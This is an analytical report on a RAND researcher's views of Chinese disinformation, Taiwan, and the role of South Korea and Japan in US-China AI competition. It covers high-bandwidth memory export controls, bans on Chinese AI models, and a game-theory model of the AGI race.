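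It was rarely clear who was behind a false story. In 2018, a typhoon stranded travellers at an airport in Osaka, and online posts falsely claimed that China's consulate had sent buses to rescue Taiwanese citizens while Taiwan's own office did nothing. Most researchers Harold and his co-authors met in Taiwan blamed China for the story, but in December 2019 Taiwanese prosecutors charged two Taiwanese citizens with creating and spreading it.

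The authors therefore treated their dozen examples as suspected Chinese disinformation. One interviewee told them that experts in Taiwan believed China was producing as many as 2,400 false items a day, but there was no public database to check this against. The authors also warned that blaming China for everything makes China look more powerful than it is and lets others dismiss well-founded suspicions as conspiracy theories.

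They found little evidence of similar campaigns in Singapore, the Philippines or Japan. But they finished their draft in August 2019, before Chinese officials and state media began claiming that the US Army had brought COVID-19 to China.

Harold and his co-authors wanted the US military to train its people to recognise false stories and to build trust with communities around its bases, where China might try to stir up opposition. They also suggested creating a database of Chinese operations and sharing more information with allies. They left open whether the money would be better spent on countering other kinds of Chinese influence.

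### Will China invade Taiwan?

Harold was one of six contributors to ChinaFile's *Will Beijing Invade Taiwan?* in July 2021, when several current and former US officials had recently warned of war. He thought Xi had strong reasons to avoid one, because China could not be sure of winning and the United States and Japan would very probably fight on Taiwan's side. In his view, China preferred to "win without fighting", and its military activity around the island was partly meant to frighten people. He still thought war was possible and that Taiwan and the United States should do more to deter it.

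This fits the later RAND finding that the PLA's doubts about itself probably make Xi more cautious. But it also depends on China's leaders still believing that the United States and Japan would intervene. If they stopped believing this, an invasion would look much less risky, which is one reason Harold's concern with keeping allies together matters for Taiwan.

Another contributor worried less about a planned invasion than about an accident leading to an exchange of missiles, and wanted the United States to say clearly that it would not stand by if China attacked.

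## Why does he see Asian allies as important to AI competition with China?

Harold sees Asian allies as important because they have things that both the United States and China want for AI, such as components, customers and a say in global rules. He made this case for South Korea in an October 2025 Expert Insights paper, *The Republic of Korea Is a Key Partner for the United States* (Harold, 2025). The paper extends to AI his older argument that US allies can do more about China by working together.

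### What does South Korea bring?

Harold's list of assets includes South Korea's own AI industry, with its advanced models, companies, university laboratories and experts. South Korean authors published 68,404 AI papers between 2010 and 2021, according to *Assessing South Korea's AI Ecosystem*, a study by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre. That put the country 11th in the world, behind Japan and Italy. The number of papers is a poor measure of quality, and the count ends before ChatGPT came out, but it suggests that South Korea is a useful partner rather than a third AI superpower.

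According to a summary of Harold's November 2025 appearance on CBS Eye on the World (2025), John Batchelor's radio programme, he said that South Korea aims to become the third-largest AI power and to offer reliable models as an alternative to untrustworthy Chinese technology. This could help the United States even when American firms lose the sale, because a Southeast Asian government that is wary of depending on either Washington or Beijing might buy a Korean model when it would not buy an American one.

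South Korea also has ties with other countries that matter for AI. Harold names the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, Japan, Taiwan and six countries in Southeast Asia, and wants Washington and Seoul to coordinate their diplomacy towards them. Some of this coordination has since happened through Pax Silica, a US-led declaration from January 2026 on the semiconductor supply chain. South Korea had signed it by April, and so had five of the eleven places on Harold's list: the Emirates, India, Japan, the Philippines and Singapore. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* notes that Taiwan supported it. Saudi Arabia, Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Vietnam had not signed, so Korean diplomacy might add most there. The list of signatories doesn't show whether South Korea persuaded anyone to join.

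Harold thinks South Korea's soft power can help shape norms and technical standards too. South Korea hosted an international AI summit in May 2024, where leading developers made voluntary safety commitments. China is competing for the same influence. In *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, a commentary for the London think tank Chatham House, Kynge (2026) argues that China wants to set the rules for AI as its models catch up with American ones.

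All these assets are less useful to Washington if South Korea won't use them against China. Harold says the two allies share key values and perceptions of threat. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a Washington think tank, was more doubtful when it compared seven US alliances in the same month. It judged South Korea reluctant to use its economic and military power to counter China, but Japan willing to cooperate in several important areas. The two views are partly compatible, since a country can fear China and still avoid provoking it because China is its largest trading partner. But Harold recommends that South Korea take steps that would provoke China.

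### Memory chips and export controls

High-bandwidth memory is the clearest case of an ally controlling something China needs. An AI processor can calculate much faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it sits idle much of the time. High-bandwidth memory reduces this idle time by stacking memory chips beside the processor, with thousands of short connections between the stack and the processor. A Chinese firm that designs a good processor but can't get this memory has a much less useful product. This is a newer form of the dependence on foreign suppliers that Harold and Hodiak described in 2020.

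Three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The market researcher Counterpoint estimated that in the second quarter of 2025, shortly before Harold's paper, SK hynix had 62 per cent of shipments, the American firm Micron 21 per cent and Samsung 17 per cent. These shares change quickly as each company releases new products, but because the two South Korean firms supplied almost four-fifths, the United States could not have cut China off by restricting Micron alone. *South Korea and the HBM Bottleneck*, a student policy project by Li, Anderson and colleagues, also treats HBM as the critical bottleneck in US efforts to limit China's computing power and calls for an approach centred on allies.

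Harold recommends that the United States and South Korea deepen their cooperation on the AI supply chain while "restricting or closing off" China's access to advanced inputs. Washington had already acted alone in December 2024, when it began requiring licences for sales of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, including memory that foreign firms make with American technology. But South Korean cooperation could make such controls more effective, because officials in Seoul are better placed to notice suspicious orders and could restrict products that contain no American technology.

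South Korean companies bear most of the cost. They lose Chinese customers, and Samsung and SK hynix both have large memory factories in China. Beijing could retaliate against those factories, or Washington could block their supply of equipment. The companies' losses depend on how far the controls go. A ban on the most advanced memory would still let them sell ordinary memory for phones and computers, but banning a wider range of chips would hurt them much more.

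*Technology Innovation, Economic Growth, and Geopolitics Policy Options for South Korea* (Kang, Shlapak and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy game that tested how South Koreans might weigh these costs. Players discussed what a government should do in two imagined scenarios, with one team focused on security and diplomacy and the other on growth and innovation. In one scenario, the United States tightened its measures against China and put indirect pressure on South Korea. In the other, China offered South Korea incentives to cooperate on semiconductors.

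Both teams wanted to stay close to the United States, even though they expected its policies to hurt the South Korean economy. They thought the benefits of moving towards China didn't justify the risk, and some players considered China untrustworthy. They expected South Korean chipmakers to suffer in the short term but perhaps gain later, if the controls held back Chinese competitors. Much of the discussion was about how the firms could survive until then, and one suggestion was US subsidies.

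This supports Harold's choice of partner and partly supports his policy, since Kang and colleagues recommended that South Korea agree on common export controls with the United States and others. But they also wanted South Korea to keep a basis for its ties with China. Controls on a few advanced products would fit that advice better than closing off China's access. A game also can't show what a company will do when it is losing real money for an uncertain long-term gain. Controls make it harder for Chinese memory firms to buy good equipment, but they also give those firms Chinese customers who can no longer buy from South Korea.

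Washington has also weakened its own case. In December 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 processor, which includes high-bandwidth memory, to approved customers in China. South Korean officials could reasonably ask why their companies should give up sales that an American company may make. *Invested Allies*, a study of US-South Korean economic ties, describes real gains from closer integration, because South Korea wants to depend less on China and its firms face growing Chinese competition. It also warns that disputes between the two allies could crowd out this work.

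### Japan as a second partner

RAND's *Japan Is a Critical Partner for U.S. in AI Competition with China* (2025) came out two weeks before the South Korean paper and makes much the same argument. It lists Japan's strengths as advanced AI, key supply chain inputs, a market it can close, influence over norms and its own ties with powerful third countries. The two papers are so alike that Harold may have written this one too, but the resemblance isn't enough to attribute it to him.

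In the radio interview, he said that Japan was building on US technology to develop models tailored to local needs, for use in Southeast Asia. He described a different role for South Korea, which wants to be an AI power in its own right. A Japanese model built on American technology keeps American firms involved, but it may appeal less to buyers who want to avoid depending on those firms.

Japan might be the easier partner. It already cooperates with the United States on AI safety and export controls, according to ITIF (2025), a Washington technology think tank. Some Japanese politicians worry more about American commitment than their own. Medill, Northwestern University's journalism school, reported that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Japanese lawmakers urged the United States to stay focused on the alliance in AI and critical minerals.

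### Can a ban keep out Chinese AI?

Harold wants the United States and South Korea to bar Chinese AI firms from their markets on grounds of national security and reciprocity. Reciprocity presumably refers to China's barriers to foreign AI services, such as its block on ChatGPT.

A ban's effect would depend on how people use Chinese AI. If they use a chatbot app or pay to send questions to a company's servers, the government can order app stores to remove the app and forbid the company to take customers. This also stops users from sending their data to that company. South Korea tried a limited version in February 2025, when its privacy regulator had new downloads of the Chinese company DeepSeek's AI app suspended. Downloads resumed in April after the company changed its privacy practices.

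Open-weight models are much harder to block. A company that has downloaded one can run it on its own computers without contact with the Chinese developer. It can also modify the model, copy it and build products on it. If the United States later expelled the developer, those copies would still work. The ban would cut off the developer's income and direct support, but a government would have to regulate the American or South Korean companies using the models to remove them.

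Some well-known American companies use Chinese AI models. In October 2025, Airbnb's chief executive confirmed that the company used Qwen, a model from the Chinese firm Alibaba, and called it good, fast and cheap. A government could bar Chinese models from its own contract work and from sensitive infrastructure.

Unlike a general ban on Chinese firms, this rule leaves most private companies alone, but where it applies, it covers the model itself as well as the firm that made it. A government can enforce it through contracts and inspections, though a supplier might not know that a product it bought contains a modified Chinese model.

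Another option is to offer users better alternatives to Chinese models. In *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, Daniels and Dohmen (2026) call for more support for open models in the United States, incentives for firms to license them permissively, and recalibrated export controls. Unlike a ban, this addresses the reasons companies choose Chinese models, and it could work in countries that would never agree to a ban. The disadvantage is that China could also download the American models.

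Bans may become more effective if Chinese developers stop offering their most powerful models as free downloads. Fedasiuk (2026) expects this to happen in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. Customers would then need the developer's servers or permission, and governments could block both. Older open models would remain in use but gradually fall behind.

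South Korea would risk more than the United States by imposing a ban. Harold has pointed out that China punished South Korea economically for accepting a US missile-defence battery. He doesn't ask South Korea to act alone, and a joint ban might spread the blame, but China could still retaliate only against the weaker country.

### Laboratories and armed forces

Harold also recommends tighter security at universities and AI research laboratories. Export controls do little good if someone can copy a chip design or a model's parameters from a poorly protected computer. This is especially relevant to South Korea, because CSET found that China was its second most important partner in AI research, after the United States. About 31 per cent of South Korea's AI papers had a foreign co-author.

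These figures are also a reason to be careful about restricting joint research. Most of it is published in papers that anyone can read, so ending it would protect few secrets, and South Korean researchers would lose ideas and colleagues. Rules about who can enter a laboratory or copy unpublished data would disrupt research less than a ban on working with Chinese scientists, and would also protect against thieves outside research partnerships.

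Harold wants the two allies to cooperate more on military AI. This fits his finding, with Cozad and colleagues, that the PLA expects AI to become more important in war. In the radio interview, he discussed South Korea's request for nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons, which could track Chinese and North Korean vessels. The request had surprised him, or at least observers, and he took it as a sign of greater public willingness to help deter China.

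One request is weak evidence against the Carnegie Endowment's judgement, especially since South Korea has its own reasons to want submarines that can follow North Korean ones. On the American side, Chanlett-Avery and Lee, of the Asia Society Policy Institute, warn that Trump's transactional approach to allies and erratic foreign policy could reduce cooperation on sensitive military technology. They mention the war with Iran, which badly disrupted South Korea's energy markets. But commercial AI partnerships between the two countries are flourishing, and Chanlett-Avery and Lee ask whether these could advance the alliance's work on technology.

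### What has he said about AI safety?

Harold's clearest published statement on AI safety is his recommendation that the United States and South Korea coordinate their diplomacy "to advance standards of AI safety". He treats safety standards as a matter for allied diplomacy, alongside military cooperation and controls on technology. The recommendation doesn't show what he thinks about alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, or about the chance of a catastrophe. None of the selected works on his RAND profile is about AI.

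Coordination may be harder than it seems because South Korea has its own plans. *For the Future of AI Governance, Look to Asia*, published by IGCC, a University of California research institute, argues that officials drafting rules in Seoul and Tokyo now have great influence over how AI governance works in practice. Both governments have made domestic AI a national strategy, so they are likely to resist rules that look foreign, even technically good ones. If that is right, the United States would do better to write standards with South Korea than to ask it to adopt American ones.

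### Is it the right race?

Harold treats AI as a competition that the United States should try to win. Other researchers disagree about what winning would involve. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025) criticizes US national security circles for imagining a sprint to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking on most or all economically and militarily important tasks. It recommends preparing for a marathon in which the advantage goes to the country that spreads AI most widely through its economy.

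Allies matter whether the AI race is a sprint or a marathon, but for different reasons. In a sprint, South Korea's most valuable contribution is probably its memory chips, because withholding them could slow China at a decisive time. In a marathon, its factories and customers matter more. CSIS's *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* takes the second view and sees South Korea as a link between American inventions and their use in manufacturing. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, from the New York research firm Rhodium Group, adds that a focus on chips, cloud computing and leading models overstates the US position because it leaves out raw materials, mobile networks and devices, where China could do well. This criticism applies to only part of Harold's paper, which also covers markets and third countries.

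A third group at RAND, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), asked whether racing makes sense. *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* presents a simple mathematical model of two equally placed countries. Each chooses either to develop AGI at a normal pace or to accelerate by putting less effort into reducing risks. The country that develops AGI first receives a benefit A, and the other receives a smaller benefit B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a harm c, which represents dangers such as misuse, loss of control or war.

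If one country accelerates and its rival does not, the first gains (0.5 − x)(A − B) before the cost, c. If the gain is greater than c, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does. The result is a prisoner's dilemma in which both accelerate and end up worse off than if neither had. If c is greater than the gain, neither has a reason to accelerate as long as it trusts the other not to.

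Suppose, for illustration, that A is 10, B is 2 and x is a quarter, so the gain from accelerating alone is 2. The table shows what happens when the cost is low and when it is high.

| Shared cost of acceleration | Neither accelerates | Only one accelerates | Both accelerate |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 1 | 6 each | 7 for the faster country, 3 for the slower | 5 each |
| c = 3 | 6 each | 5 for the faster country, 1 for the slower | 3 each |

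When the cost is low, a country can raise its result from 6 to 7 by accelerating, so restraint breaks down. When the cost is high, accelerating lowers the result from 6 to 5, but a country that expects its rival to accelerate will still accelerate, because it then gets 3 instead of 1. Abraham and colleagues conclude that the two governments would need a shared view of the risks and a way to verify each other's promises. Harold and his co-authors met the same difficulty in their 2016 proposal on cyberattacks.

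The model can't be used to judge whether Harold's export controls are wise, because it treats the two countries as equals and the controls are meant to give the United States a lead. If China couldn't catch up by accelerating, it would have less reason to try, and the United States could be more careful without falling behind. But a secure lead might also tempt Washington to accelerate, or convince Beijing that any American offer of restraint was a trick to keep China behind.

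A more basic objection is that this kind of economic rivalry is itself dangerous. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *China and the United States Are Racing Towards Different Ends in AI* argues that post-war prosperity depended on institutions, such as the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, that limited economic competition to keep the peace. It argues that the current disregard for these institutions has increased military spending and the risk of war. Closing markets and withholding chips would add to that disregard. Harold's appeal to reciprocity partly answers this objection, since China restricts access too, but it is an argument about fairness and doesn't reduce the danger.

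Singer (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China Don't Need an AI Grand Bargain* that the two countries can cooperate on AI without trusting each other or agreeing on everything. Harold's 2016 report held that China would negotiate seriously only if refusing had worse consequences. On that reasoning, allied control of memory chips could give Washington something to bargain with, but only if it were willing to let China buy some.
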